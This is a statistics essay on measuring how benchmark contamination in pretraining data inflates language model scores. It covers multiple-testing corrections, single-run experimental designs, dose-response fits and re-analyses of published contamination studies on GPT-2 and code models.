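The planned claim affects the correction, as the injection study by Shihab and colleagues shows. Its ranking runs from exact copies down to answers alone. The three steps in that ranking averaged 0.31, 0.26 and 0.45, and each was positive in all five seeds (p = 0.031 for each). Holm's method compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.05/3, or 0.017, and stops there because 0.031 is larger. Each corrected p-value is 0.094. Shihab and colleagues therefore describe the order as a consistent pattern whose steps are not individually significant.

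Committing in advance to claim either the whole order or nothing would have allowed a stronger conclusion. All three tests would then have needed to be significant at 0.05, with no correction, because a false claim would require a false positive on a step that wasn't real. The p-value for the whole order would have been 0.031. The drawback of this plan is that if one step fails, nothing can be claimed. It also would not have solved the other problem with this comparison, the smaller dose in the paraphrase arm.

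An earlier study, *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024), used false-discovery control to screen finished models for contamination. It predicted each model's benchmark score from its score on a comparison benchmark, using other models to correct for differences in difficulty, and counted a score well above the prediction as contamination. The study tested 20 well-known models and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure separately to each benchmark and type of comparison.

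On HellaSwag, with newly generated questions as the comparison, Mistral-7b had a p-value of 0.0024 and Llama-2-Instruct-70b had 0.0041. The first two thresholds for 20 tests are 0.0025 and 0.0050, so both models were flagged. Llama-3-70b, at 0.0101, was above the next threshold of 0.0075. Holm or Bonferroni would have flagged only Mistral-7b. The study had 11 such groups of 20 tests, and treating all 220 tests as one family would have lowered the first threshold from 0.0025 to 0.0002.

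*Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of error control to individual questions. It selects one set of questions for comparing several models and counts a question as contaminated if any of the models trained on it, so each added model requires another test per question.

### One pooled test instead of many

If a leak is expected to raise scores on every benchmark, the laboratory can average the contaminated-minus-control difference over all the benchmarks for each pair of runs, then run one paired t-test on those averages. Because this is a single test, it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. It also accounts for correlations between benchmarks, since these are already reflected in the spread of the averages.

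Averaging effects across benchmarks works when the laboratory has chosen the benchmarks and their weights beforehand, expects the effects to go in the same direction, and measures them on a comparable scale. If a leak raises one score and lowers another, the average can be zero even though both effects are real. A significant average also doesn't show which benchmark was affected.

Counting significant results is a poor substitute. It treats p = 0.049 and p = 0.0001 alike and ignores every estimate that just missed significance. If four models all have a real effect and each test has 60 percent power, all four will be significant only 13 percent of the time. Counts are also hard to judge when tests are correlated. If there were no effect, 3 percent of studies with 24 independent tests would have four or more significant results. If the tests came in 12 identical pairs, the figure would be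 12 percent.

Counting how many models have a significant gain can understate the evidence for an overall effect. Of the four GSM8K models that Opoku and Banahene contaminated, only two had a significant gain on unseen paraphrases when tested alone. But all 16 runs were positive, and the interval for the pooled gain of 19 points was well above zero.

They call this a descriptive average because the models differ so much. The interval applies to new seeds and new questions, but only for these four models. Generalizing to other models requires treating each model's average as one observation, which gives an interval from about −2 to 40 points (p = 0.064).

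When a paper publishes only p-values, Fisher's method can combine independent ones. For three p-values with product *P*, and *L* = −ln *P*, the combined p-value is *P* × (1 + *L* + *L*²/2). Dekoninck and colleagues judged it highly likely that Llama-3-70b and Llama-2-Instruct-70b were contaminated on several benchmarks, although in the comparison with new questions each model had a significant result after correction on only one. On the other three benchmarks, Llama-3-70b's p-values were 0.155, 0.010 and 0.058, which combine to 0.005. Llama-2-Instruct-70b's were 0.147, 0.586 and 0.329, which combine to 0.31. These combined values are approximate because the tests share reference models. They support contamination on at least one more benchmark for Llama-3-70b but give little evidence of it for Llama-2-Instruct-70b.

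## When each condition is trained only once

The tests so far need an estimate of run-to-run variation, which a single run per condition cannot provide. Repeating a large pretraining run often takes too much compute. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) spent 15 days on eight graphics processors training one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and they included ten separate experiments in that run.

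Researchers who train each condition only once can leak different benchmark items to different models, vary the amount of contamination, compare scores on items that match the training data with scores on items that do not, or estimate run-to-run variation from runs that use less compute. Each of these methods supports a narrower conclusion than repeated training would.

### Leaking different items to different models

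In Singh's experiment, every task offered four answers, and a private record linked the task's code to the correct answer. Singh trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. Each combination of model and programming language had 1,024 tasks. Adapter A learned the records for half of them, and adapter B learned the rest. Both adapters then answered all 1,024 tasks, so every task had one exposed score and one unexposed score.

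The same tasks appear on both sides of this comparison, so their difficulty cancels. Differences in general ability cancel too. Suppose adapter A is *g* points better than adapter B on every task, and exposure adds *τ* points. The exposed score minus the unexposed score is then *τ* + *g* on tasks leaked to A and *τ* − *g* on tasks leaked to B. The halves are equal in size, so the average is *τ*.

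| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 2.78 to 3.66 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 5.71 to 8.68 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 9.85 to 11.47 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 2.97 to 5.56 |

An adapter that was not exposed to the private records can only guess, so its expected score is 25 percent whatever its training seed. A score of 35.67 percent over 1,024 tasks is strong evidence that exposure changed that model's answers, even without a second seed.

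The size of the effect is less certain, because another seed could produce an adapter that learns the records better or worse. The intervals omit this variation because all eight adapters share one seed. The study's 589,824 generated answers do not reduce this uncertainty, since they came from those eight adapters and the two original models, which answered three versions of each task 16 times.

Treating the four effects as four observations roughly allows for variation from retraining. Their mean is 6.3 points, with a t interval from 1.0 to 11.6. This interval reflects both random variation between training runs and real differences between models and languages, and the shared seed may hide some of the random variation. Still, it is a better guide to the effect we might see in a new model than an interval less than one point wide.

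Singh also treats the differences between the four effects as real, noting that the SQL effect is more than three times as large in Gemma as in Mistral. Each effect comes from only one pair of adapters, which is weak support for this. Gemma also answered the SQL tasks at a sampling temperature of 1.8, with the adapter's weights scaled by 0.4375, while Mistral used 0.7 and 0.3125. The models may respond differently to a leak, but the settings or the training runs could also explain part of the gap.

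### Several doses within one run

A single model can also be trained on some benchmark questions more often than others. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) pooled questions from seven benchmarks and divided them into groups. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted the others 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, depending on the group. The table gives the accuracy of their smallest and largest models, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla scaling law recommends for a given training budget.

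| Copies of each question | 0 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

As in other comparisons of leaked with unleaked items, if a seed improves the whole model, that improvement cancels out. But a seed that makes the model memorize unusually well widens the gaps at every dose. The five points in each row come from one training run, so they cannot show how much the curve would move with another seed.

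The design also requires that leaking some questions not change the model's accuracy on the others. Benchmarks contain many near-duplicates, so a leaked question could help a model answer an unleaked one. For example, two questions asked how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". Bordt and colleagues removed such near-duplicates, discarding 29,756 of the 33,410 questions from one benchmark. On the 10,000 unleaked questions, a heavily contaminated model scored 42.2 percent and a clean one 41.9 percent, so spillover was probably small. Spillover could be larger if an unfiltered benchmark leaked.

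To study forgetting, they trained the 124-million-parameter model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount of text and inserted the questions only between the first and second multiples. After one more multiple of clean text, every dose still raised accuracy. After five more, they found no remaining difference, even at 144 copies. New text mattered, because when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the effect on the model's prediction loss stopped fading before it reached zero.

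Bordt and colleagues describe the contamination as completely forgotten, but a comparison of this size could miss a small effect. With 2,000 leaked and 10,000 unleaked questions, the accuracy gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a 90 percent interval extends about two points either way. They left out contamination with a single copy for a similar reason. In preliminary tests, it often changed accuracy by one or two points, which was within their margin of error.

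Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with their larger model, trained on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla amount. With the copies spread through training, four copies raised accuracy by about one point and 144 copies by 19. The four-copy group had 8,000 questions and the unleaked group 10,000, so a random split alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.7 points. The random assignment of questions could therefore easily explain the one-point gap, but not the 19-point gap.

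Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted another set of questions only early in training. By the end, the effect on these was significant at the smallest dose, four copies, and at the largest, but not at 12 or 36 copies. If four copies have a lasting effect, 12 and 36 should too, and they suspect that the groups of questions differed from the start. Chance could also explain the pattern. They used 90 percent intervals, so if no effect remained at the three smaller doses and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the three would still look significant in 27 percent of such studies.

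The original OLMo-2-1B model can be used to check whether the question groups differ in difficulty, because it began with the same weights and saw the same data in the same order, apart from the experiments. If it also does better on the four-copy group than on the unleaked questions, the four-copy questions were easier, and a difference in differences would correct for that.

The papers also disagree about the highest dose. Bordt and Pawelczyk write that a lasting effect at 144 copies agrees with the earlier study. But that study reported no remaining difference in its main run, and a significant one only when weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at each step, was turned off. The discrepancy could come from model size, since the newer model is about 12 times as large, or from the training seed.

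### Fitting a curve across runs

A laboratory that can afford five runs may prefer to give each a different dose instead of repeating two conditions. Suppose it obtains these invented scores:

| Copies of the benchmark | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 60.3 | 60.1 | 61.4 | 61.2 | 62.5 |

No condition has a second run, but a fitted line allows the runs to share information:

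1. Fit a straight line. It rises by 0.55 points for every ten copies.
2. Subtract the line from the scores, which leaves 0.30, −0.45, 0.30, −0.45 and 0.30. The squares add up to 0.675.
3. Divide by 3, the number of runs minus two, because the line has a height and a slope. The square root is 0.47 points, which serves as the estimate of run-to-run variation.
4. Divide 0.47 by √10 to get the standard error of the slope, 0.15. The 10 is the sum of the squared distances of the doses from their mean, counted in steps of ten copies.
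5. Compute t = 0.55/0.15 = 3.67. With 3 degrees of freedom, p = 0.035.

The estimated inflation at 40 copies is 2.2 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 4.1. The first and last runs alone also differ by 2.2 points, but two runs give no standard error.

This calculation assumes that the effect grows linearly with dose and that scores vary equally at every dose. If the true curve bends, the fit counts the bend as random variation. Three clean runs and two with 40 copies would make the standard error 28 percent smaller for the same run-to-run variation, but would not measure the effect at the doses in between.

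Real dose-response curves can bend sharply. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near those of the clean models up to ten copies, then jumped to near the maximum at around 100. A straight line fitted to these results would overstate the effect of a small leak.

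Schaeffer and colleagues trained one model for each combination of size and dose. They chose this design because it gives tighter control than using several doses in one run, and every model is tested on the same problems. But each comparison between doses also includes chance variation between training runs. That variation hardly matters for the jump, which is very large and appears at several model sizes. It matters more for small doses and for the exact shape of the curve.

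Their most striking claim depends on that shape. For each dose, they fitted an equation that predicts a model's loss on the test set from its training compute:

loss = *E* + *C*₀ × compute^(−*α*)

*E* is the loss that remains however much compute is added. Its estimate for clean data was 3.594. Almost every model trained with even one copy of the test set had a lower loss than that, so the equation implies that no amount of clean training could match them. But the equation has three adjustable numbers and the study fitted it to only five model sizes, which leaves two degrees of freedom. With so few, the curve can fit closely, as it did here (the average error was below 0.01), even if another set of runs would give a different *E*. Repeating some of the clean runs would show how stable the estimate is.

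Comparing curves from different studies also requires a common measure of dose. A hundred copies of MATH contain about 140 million tokens. If they count toward a budget of 20 tokens per parameter, they make up 21 percent of the training data for the smallest model and 2 percent for the largest. *The Contamination Paradox* measures dose as the benchmark's share of the training tokens and lets the response depend on model size. It argues that a model memorizes a test set when it has enough capacity and memorizing reduces its training loss enough. If so, a few copies can have a large effect in a short run and almost none in a long one.

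Combining runs this way uses more data, but it assumes that share and size capture everything important about the leak. Timing also matters, since Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions spread evenly through training. Two runs with the same share of leaked tokens can therefore give different scores, and if larger doses also tend to come later in training, the curve's apparent dose effect will include the effect of timing.

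### Comparing matched items with the rest

Developers who discover a possible leak after training can compare the items that match the training text with those that do not. Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, did this for models that answer spoken questions. They flagged a question if it shared a sequence of 6 to 13 tokens with their synthetic training data, then used a random-removal test:

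1. Remove the flagged questions and compute the score on the rest.
2. Remove the same number of questions at random, and repeat this 100 times.
3. Count how often the random removals give a score as low as the one in step 1. That share is the one-sided p-value.

They tested four models on three benchmarks with a threshold of 0.01, and one of the 12 results was significant. It came from a 300-question benchmark with 23 flagged questions. The published percentages give the number of flagged questions that each model got right:

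| Synthetic data in training | Flagged questions right, of 23 | Score on the other 277 | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krist, 47% | 16 | 50.5% | 0.10 |
| Quest, 34% | 14 | 66.8% | 0.82 |
| Krist, 35%; Quest, 6% | 18 | 48.0% | Below 0.01 |
| Krist, 33%; Quest, 27% | 17 | 47.3% | 0.02 |

Krist consists of spoken web documents, and Quest consists of spoken questions and answers. The last two models differ by one correct answer on the flagged questions, but only one result counts as significant. The p-values are also imprecise because they are based on 100 random removals. Counting all possible removals gives p-values of about 0.004 and 0.012, which are similar amounts of evidence. A Bonferroni correction for 12 tests raises the smaller one to 0.052.

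On another benchmark, the test could not have produced a significant result. Only four of its 1,000 questions were flagged, and the models scored about 43 percent. Even if a model got all four right, random removals would match that about 3.5 percent of the time, so no p-value could fall below 0.01. The four nonsignificant results from that benchmark therefore cannot show whether the leak affected those questions, although four questions could hardly have changed the total score.

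The random-removal test also assumes that the flagged questions would have been as easy as the others without the leak. This may be false, because text that appears often on the web tends to concern well-known facts, which a model can learn without seeing the benchmark. The model would then score higher on the flagged questions even if the leak had no effect. If the flagged questions were instead harder than average, the test could miss a real effect.

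The Quest model, which was trained without Krist, provides a partial control. Of the 23 flagged questions, 20 matched Krist and only five matched Quest. The Quest model got 61 percent of the flagged questions right and 67 percent of the others, while the three models trained with Krist did 19 to 30 percentage points better on the flagged questions than on the others. This makes it less likely that the flagged questions were simply easy, though 23 questions is a small sample and the two kinds of training data differ in other ways.

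Udandarao and colleagues conclude that contamination was not a major cause of their gains. The effect sizes support this conclusion better than the p-values do. Removing the flagged questions lowered the score by at most 2.3 points, while adding Quest alone had raised it by 19. They acknowledge that they would need to retrain to answer the causal question.

The rule for flagging an item can also change the result. In *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a 1-billion-parameter model showed a significant effect on the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP when a match required 13 consecutive tokens, but not when it required 20. The test sorts items by the share of their tokens that fall inside a match:

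| Share of matched tokens | Items | Score | Standard errors from the overall mean of 82.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 5,904 | 81.1 | −2.53 |
| 20% or more | 3,632 | 84.2 | 3.23 |
| Under 80% | 6,576 | 80.8 | −3.25 |
| 80% or more | 2,960 | 85.5 | 4.85 |

Wang and colleagues report an effect only if all four values are more than two standard errors from the mean. The four rows come from dividing the same items in two ways, and the first row comes closest to failing this criterion. It contains 62 percent of the items, so its score cannot be far from the overall mean.

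A longer required match flags fewer items, so that first group grows and its score moves closer to the mean. If the gap between the first two rows stayed at 3.1 points but the second row's share of the items fell from 38 to 25 percent, the first row would be about 1.8 standard errors below the mean. The verdict would change even though the flagged items had the same advantage. The nonsignificant result at 20 tokens is therefore weak evidence that the leak had no effect.

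If the matched items were no easier to begin with, the leak raised the DROP score by about 1.2 points, the difference between 82.3 and 81.1. The 4.7-point gap between the last two rows compares groups of items, so it doesn't measure how much the leak inflated the benchmark score. Scoring the same groups with a model trained without the matching text would show how much of either gap comes from differences in difficulty.

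### Borrowing the run-to-run variation

When a laboratory has one contaminated and one control model, it can estimate the standard deviation from other runs. The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on ARC Challenge. The difference between two single runs from the same recipe would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.80, or 1.13 points. An estimate from ten runs has 9 degrees of freedom, so the difference has to exceed 2.262 × 1.13, or about 2.6 points, to be significant at 0.05. On HellaSwag, where the standard deviation was 0.21 points, the threshold is 0.7 points.

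As with a pilot, the figure may not carry over to a different training setup, and two runs are too few to check whether it does. It also comes from clean models, and contaminated models may differ in how much they memorize.

Estimating the variation between training runs from smaller models is particularly risky. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on the same 7 billion tokens, including four copies of the benchmark questions raised accuracy by 5 points at 124 million parameters and by 20 points at 1.6 billion. If the standard deviation of the effect grew in proportion to the effect, 1 point in the small model would become 4 points in the large one. A laboratory that used the small model's figure for the large model would then calculate a standard error four times too small.

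It is safer to report how much the effect would have to vary between training runs to change the conclusion. Singh's smallest effect was 3.22 points, with a standard error of 0.22 from the tasks. Its 95 percent interval would include zero only if the effect's standard deviation across training runs were above about 1.6 points. Readers can compare that figure with any evidence they have about similar models.

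A laboratory can get evidence from the same model by branching the run, which means saving a checkpoint and continuing training from it several times, with and without the leak, using a new data order for each pair. Bordt and Pawelczyk used short continuations to test whether their experiments interfered with one another. Continuing training with the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so those two benchmarks could not have been used for independent experiments in one run.

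A laboratory that repeats such branches with several seeds can apply a paired t-test to the results. The conclusion covers only continued training from that checkpoint because the branches, like those of Gao and colleagues, do not capture variation that arises in training before the split.

Short branches can also overstate the effect that remains at the end of training. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of four benchmarks into a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After they completed 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared, leaving about two points. A laboratory that ended its branches right after the leak would have measured the 17-point gain, however many seeds it used.

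## Two published studies judged by these standards

Jiang and colleagues could repeat their pretraining because their model, GPT-2-small, has only 124 million parameters. They trained it three times without a leak, three times with leaked texts, and three times with leaked texts and answers, using the same three seeds in each condition.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence*, raised three objections to that study: its tasks involved only English text, so inputs and outputs resembled each other more than a program resembles its description; it used only GPT-2 models; and it had no significance test. They kept these objections in the enlarged 2026 version of their paper.

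### Running the missing test

The third objection is accurate, but the published means and standard deviations are enough to run Welch's t-test. A paired test would need the individual scores, which the paper does not give. In the table, standard deviations are in parentheses, and each p-value is from a test comparing a leak with no leak. SST-2, the film-review task, has 67,349 sentences here. CNN/Daily Mail is a set of 11,490 news articles to summarize, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

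| Benchmark | No leak | Texts leaked | Texts and answers leaked | p, texts | p, texts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, accuracy | 48.34 (2.32) | 54.89 (0.80) | 51.02 (0.35) | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 22.87 (0.09) | 23.03 (0.05) | 23.13 (0.09) | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| SQuAD, word overlap | 9.07 (0.19) | 9.78 (0.12) | 11.45 (0.58) | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 | 24.76 (1.33) | 26.84 (0.45) | 28.80 (0.08) | 0.10 | 0.03 |

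Five of the eight differences are significant without correction, but none is significant after Holm's correction. But ROUGE-1 is only one of eight measures of the summaries. Across all 22 comparisons in the paper, two remain significant after Holm's correction, both for summaries after a leak that included answers. An automatic rating of factual consistency rose from 0.602 to 0.747 (p = 0.0001), and the overall rating, which includes it, rose from 0.597 to 0.700 (p = 0.001).

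The test therefore supports the main claim, that leaked answers raised scores, and the evidence is clearest for summaries. On SQuAD the estimate is 2.38 points, with an interval from about 1.1 to 3.7. The p-values assume that the standard deviations were calculated by dividing by the number of runs minus one. If the software divided by the number of runs instead, the p-values would be larger, and the one for MMLU would rise from 0.024 to 0.045. The Mann-Whitney test, which Yang and colleagues use in their study, could not have found any of these effects, because its smallest two-sided p-value with three runs per condition is 0.10.

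The MMLU result is hard to interpret even though its p-value is small. The answer is A for 22.9 percent of the questions and D for 26.9 percent, so a model that always chose A would score almost exactly what the control models did. The control models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 points, while independent random guesses on 14,042 questions would give about 0.37, so the models probably gave the same letter most of the time. Switching 7 percent of the answers from A to D would be enough to inflate the score by the observed 0.26 points, even if the model had not memorized any questions or answers.

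The SST-2 scores in Jiang and colleagues' main table don't match those in an appendix, which lists the accuracy for each of the ten prompts they averaged. For the control model, the appendix figures average 43.9 percent. The main table reports a mean of 48.34 and a standard deviation of 2.32 over three runs, and no three runs with those values can include one as low as 43.9. The appendix averages for the other two versions, 49.8 for leaked texts and 52.0 for leaked texts and answers, don't match the main table either. Leaking answers along with the texts gave a higher score than leaking texts alone in the appendix, but a lower one in the main table. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and its account of why adding answers helped less on SST-2 holds only if the main table is right.

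### What the GPT-2 study controlled

Each observation in the main experiment is a complete pretraining run, which is the right unit for a claim about leaks in pretraining data. The control is less exact because Jiang and colleagues added the leaked material to the corpus without removing anything. The contaminated models therefore trained for slightly longer, and the difference grew with the number of copies. They also had no control models trained on related material. The leak with answers included the evaluation prompt as well as the items, so a model could have scored higher just by learning to respond to that prompt.

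Their other claims have less support. Scores on several benchmarks rose with the first few copies and fell after about ten. They call this effect U-shaped, although they describe an upside-down U. They specify three seeds for the main experiments and do not say whether they repeated the runs at other doses. On AG News, which tests sorting news articles by topic, the score was lowest at three copies, which they acknowledge does not fit the pattern.

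They also trained GPT-2-large, with 774 million parameters, once without a leak and once with 60 copies. ROUGE-1 rose from 27.47 to 28.43 and MMLU from 22.9 to 23.9. They write that the impact of the leak is clear at this size, but one run per condition cannot show that.

### Four kinds of leak in models of code

Yang and colleagues asked whether it matters which part of a test item leaks. If the task is to translate a program from Java to C#, an input-only leak contains the Java program and an output-only leak contains the C# program. An unpaired leak contains both programs in separate documents, and a paired leak contains them in the same document.

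The second leak in the GPT-2 study contained the texts together with their answers, so it was paired, although the study is described as a test of input-only and output-only leaks.

They pretrained two small models themselves, RoBERTa with 125 million parameters and GPT-2 with 150 million. For each leak, they removed one ordinary sample for every leaked sample they added, so the amount of training data stayed the same. They then fine-tuned the models for 50 passes through uncontaminated examples of each task. The three tasks were translating code, writing code from a description, and describing code in words.

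They could not retrain the two larger models, LLaMA with 33 billion parameters and StarCoder with 15.5 billion, so they searched the models' published training data for suitable programs and used 100 of them for each comparison. As a control, they altered these programs by hand, for example by renaming `fieldName` to `fieldIdentifier`, and tested the same models on the altered versions.

The main metrics for code, CrystalBLEU and CodeBLEU, compare the model's program with a reference program on a scale from 0 to 100. The 2026 paper reports three main results:

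- After full fine-tuning, no leak significantly raised the scores of RoBERTa or GPT-2.
- Without fine-tuning, a paired leak raised GPT-2's scores on every task. On translation from Java to C#, CrystalBLEU rose from 21.03 to 34.83 and CodeBLEU from 10.00 to 41.48.
- In LLaMA and StarCoder, only paired leaks had a significant effect. They raised code-generation scores by 5.62 to 21.82 percent.

These percentages are relative to the control score. The 5.62 percent gain is 0.68 points, from 12.10 to 12.78, and the 21.82 percent gain is 1.03 points, from 4.72 to 5.75.

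The two studies agree on the one condition they share. Both trained a small GPT-2 on inputs joined to their answers, tested it without further training, and found higher scores. Yang and colleagues tested leaks of the input alone in GPT-2 only after fine-tuning, so their result does not contradict the other study's gain of 0.71 points on SQuAD, even though the two seem to disagree.

### The p-values do not come from one test

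Yang and colleagues state that they used a two-sided Mann-Whitney test at the 0.05 level, but many of the p-values in the 2026 version are one-sided. With five scores in each group, an exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 2/252, or about 0.008, yet several results have p = 0.004 (1/252). The paper also reports p-values such as 0.992 and 1.000 where the control models scored higher, which is what a one-sided test for inflation would give. The BLEU scores for code descriptions, carried over from an earlier version, have two-sided p-values, so one table mixes both kinds.

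The choice matters most for code generation in the larger models. Doubling the published p-values gives the two-sided results below. The last column shows the results of a two-sided Welch's test computed from the published means and standard deviations.

| Model, language and metric | Gain, in points | Published p | Two-sided p | Welch's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Java, CrystalBLEU | 1.84 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.09 |
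| LLaMA, Java, CodeBLEU | 1.98 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.06 |
| StarCoder, Java, CrystalBLEU | 2.55 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.04 |
| StarCoder, Java, CodeBLEU | 1.86 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| LLaMA, Python, CrystalBLEU | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.008 | Under 0.001 |
| LLaMA, Python, CodeBLEU | 0.68 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.11 |
| StarCoder, Python, CrystalBLEU | 1.03 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| StarCoder, Python, CodeBLEU | 1.24 | 0.006 | 0.012 | Under 0.001 |

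Five of the eight results are not significant under the test the paper describes. The effect on Java generation is not in serious doubt, because the 2025 version used BLEU and another overlap metric, METEOR, and found p = 0.012 for both models on each metric. All the results for describing code remain significant. But the claim that every paired leak significantly raised the larger models' scores depends on one-sided tests.

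A one-sided test for inflation also cannot detect a drop. After an unpaired leak, GPT-2 averaged 7.12 on CodeBLEU for Java generation, compared with 7.47 for the control, and the published p-value is 1.000. A one-sided exact p-value of 1 means all five contaminated scores were below all five control scores. The two-sided value is 0.008, so the drop is significant by the stated test.

The results tables contain roughly 160 tests, and Yang and colleagues report no correction for multiple testing. With this test, a correction would leave few significant results, because five repetitions cannot produce a p-value small enough to pass a correction for even the 12 tests of GPT-2 without fine-tuning. The effect on that model is still convincing, because the CrystalBLEU gap on translation to C# is 13.8 points and the standard deviations are below 0.2.

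### What the five repetitions measure

Yang and colleagues write that they repeated all experiments five times. For LLaMA and StarCoder, which were already trained, this can only have meant generating new answers. The spread therefore reflects random decoding but not variation from the choice of programs. If the effect of altering a program varied with a standard deviation of 10 points across the 100 programs, the choice of programs would add a standard error of 1.0 point. The first gain in the table, 1.84 points, would then be 1.4 standard errors from zero instead of 2.0.

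For RoBERTa and GPT-2, they do not say whether they pretrained a new model for each repetition or fine-tuned the same pretrained model each time. The leak is in the pretraining data, so if they reused one model, they have only one independent observation per condition, and the published standard deviations are too small. Jiang and colleagues, whose study they criticize, do state that they repeated the pretraining.

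### Do the nonsignificant results exclude an effect that matters?

If the five repetitions included pretraining, Welch's intervals show how much inflation could remain after fine-tuning. The table gives four examples, all for paired leaks.

| Model, task and metric | Difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Java to C#, CodeBLEU | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.25 |
| RoBERTa, Java to C#, CodeBLEU | 0.20 | −0.13 to 0.53 |
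| RoBERTa, Python to Java, CrystalBLEU | 0.40 | −0.30 to 1.10 |
| RoBERTa, Java generation, CodeBLEU | 1.20 | −0.5 to 2.9 |

Yang and colleagues did not set a smallest effect of interest or run an equivalence test. With a margin of one point, the first two results would show that any effect is too small to matter. The last result would not, since an inflation of 2.9 points is larger than any code-generation gain the 2026 version reports for a paired leak in LLaMA or StarCoder. The Mann-Whitney test was also unlikely to detect a moderate effect in that last comparison. With five runs per condition, it misses even a difference of two standard deviations, here 2.3 points, about a third of the time.

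The results show a pattern when considered together. In the 24 comparisons for paired leaks in the two small models, the contaminated models scored higher in 19, lower in three, and the same in two. RoBERTa's 12 differences average 0.29 points, with a standard error of 0.11 if the two metrics for each task are perfectly correlated and the tasks are independent. The leak may therefore have raised RoBERTa's scores slightly even after fine-tuning. GPT-2's differences average 0.07 points, with a standard error of 0.05.

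This pooled analysis was unplanned, and shared pretraining would make the tasks less independent than it assumes. It is still a better basis for a general conclusion than 24 separate verdicts, and it suggests the average inflation in these models was well below one point.

The 2025 version concluded that all leaks except paired ones "have no impact". The 2026 version is worded more carefully, since it refers to significant overestimation and gives the range of observed differences. But it still advises developers that they need not remove unpaired or partial benchmark material from pretraining data. That advice requires evidence that the effects are small, which a p-value above 0.05 does not provide.

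### Can altered items replace a clean model?

Comparing LLaMA's scores on leaked and altered programs measures the effect of the leak only if both sets would be equally hard for a model that had seen neither. Yang and colleagues kept the length and number of branches in each program nearly the same, had a second person check each alteration, and searched the training data to make sure it didn't contain the altered versions. But changing a name can make a program less natural. A model that had never seen `fieldName` in that program might still guess it more easily than `fieldIdentifier`, and would then get a higher overlap score on the original program than on the altered one.

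Some of Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the leaked and altered programs differ in difficulty. In the unpaired condition, LLaMA's CodeBLEU score for translation from Java to C# was 7.60 percent lower on the leaked programs than on the altered ones. That difference is larger in size than the smallest gain they attribute to a paired leak, which was 5.62 percent. In the 2025 version, both models had significantly higher BLEU scores on the leaked programs when translating from C# to Java after an unpaired leak (p = 0.022 for each). Yang and colleagues called this a coincidence, because an unpaired leak does not teach the model which output belongs to which input. A difference in difficulty could also explain it, and would affect the paired comparisons too.

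The output-only condition offers a rough way to check. It includes the same task, writing Java from a description, and the same method of altering programs, but the model had not seen the descriptions. In the 2025 version, the BLEU gains were:

| Model | Paired leak | Output-only leak | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 4.41 | 0.52 | 3.89 | 0.003 |
| StarCoder | 2.43 | 1.34 | 1.09 | 0.19 |

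For LLaMA, most of the paired gain remains after subtracting the gain from the output-only condition. For StarCoder, less than half remains, and random decoding alone could explain that remainder. The subtraction is imperfect because the two conditions used different programs and exposure to the output may itself have helped. Running both sets of programs through a model whose training data contained neither would be a better check and would require no training.

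Tests on altered items are more convincing when the effect is very large. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier GPT-2 study, tested their contaminated models on MATH problems with new wording or new numbers. Scores fell from near the maximum at high doses to 0.02 percent or less. Clean models scored at most 0.04 percent on the altered problems. A difference in difficulty could not plausibly explain such a large fall, but it could much more easily explain a gap of one or two points.

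### Whether fine-tuning removes the effect

Yang and colleagues' GPT-2 results support the conclusion that large-scale fine-tuning substantially reduces the effect of a paired leak, though the researchers infer that it eliminates the effect. On translation from Java to C#, fine-tuning raised the control model's CrystalBLEU score from 21.03 to 30.88 but lowered the contaminated model's from 34.83 to 30.94. In another experiment with only 500 fine-tuning examples, the contaminated models generally remained significantly better for the first five passes through the examples, and then the gap faded.

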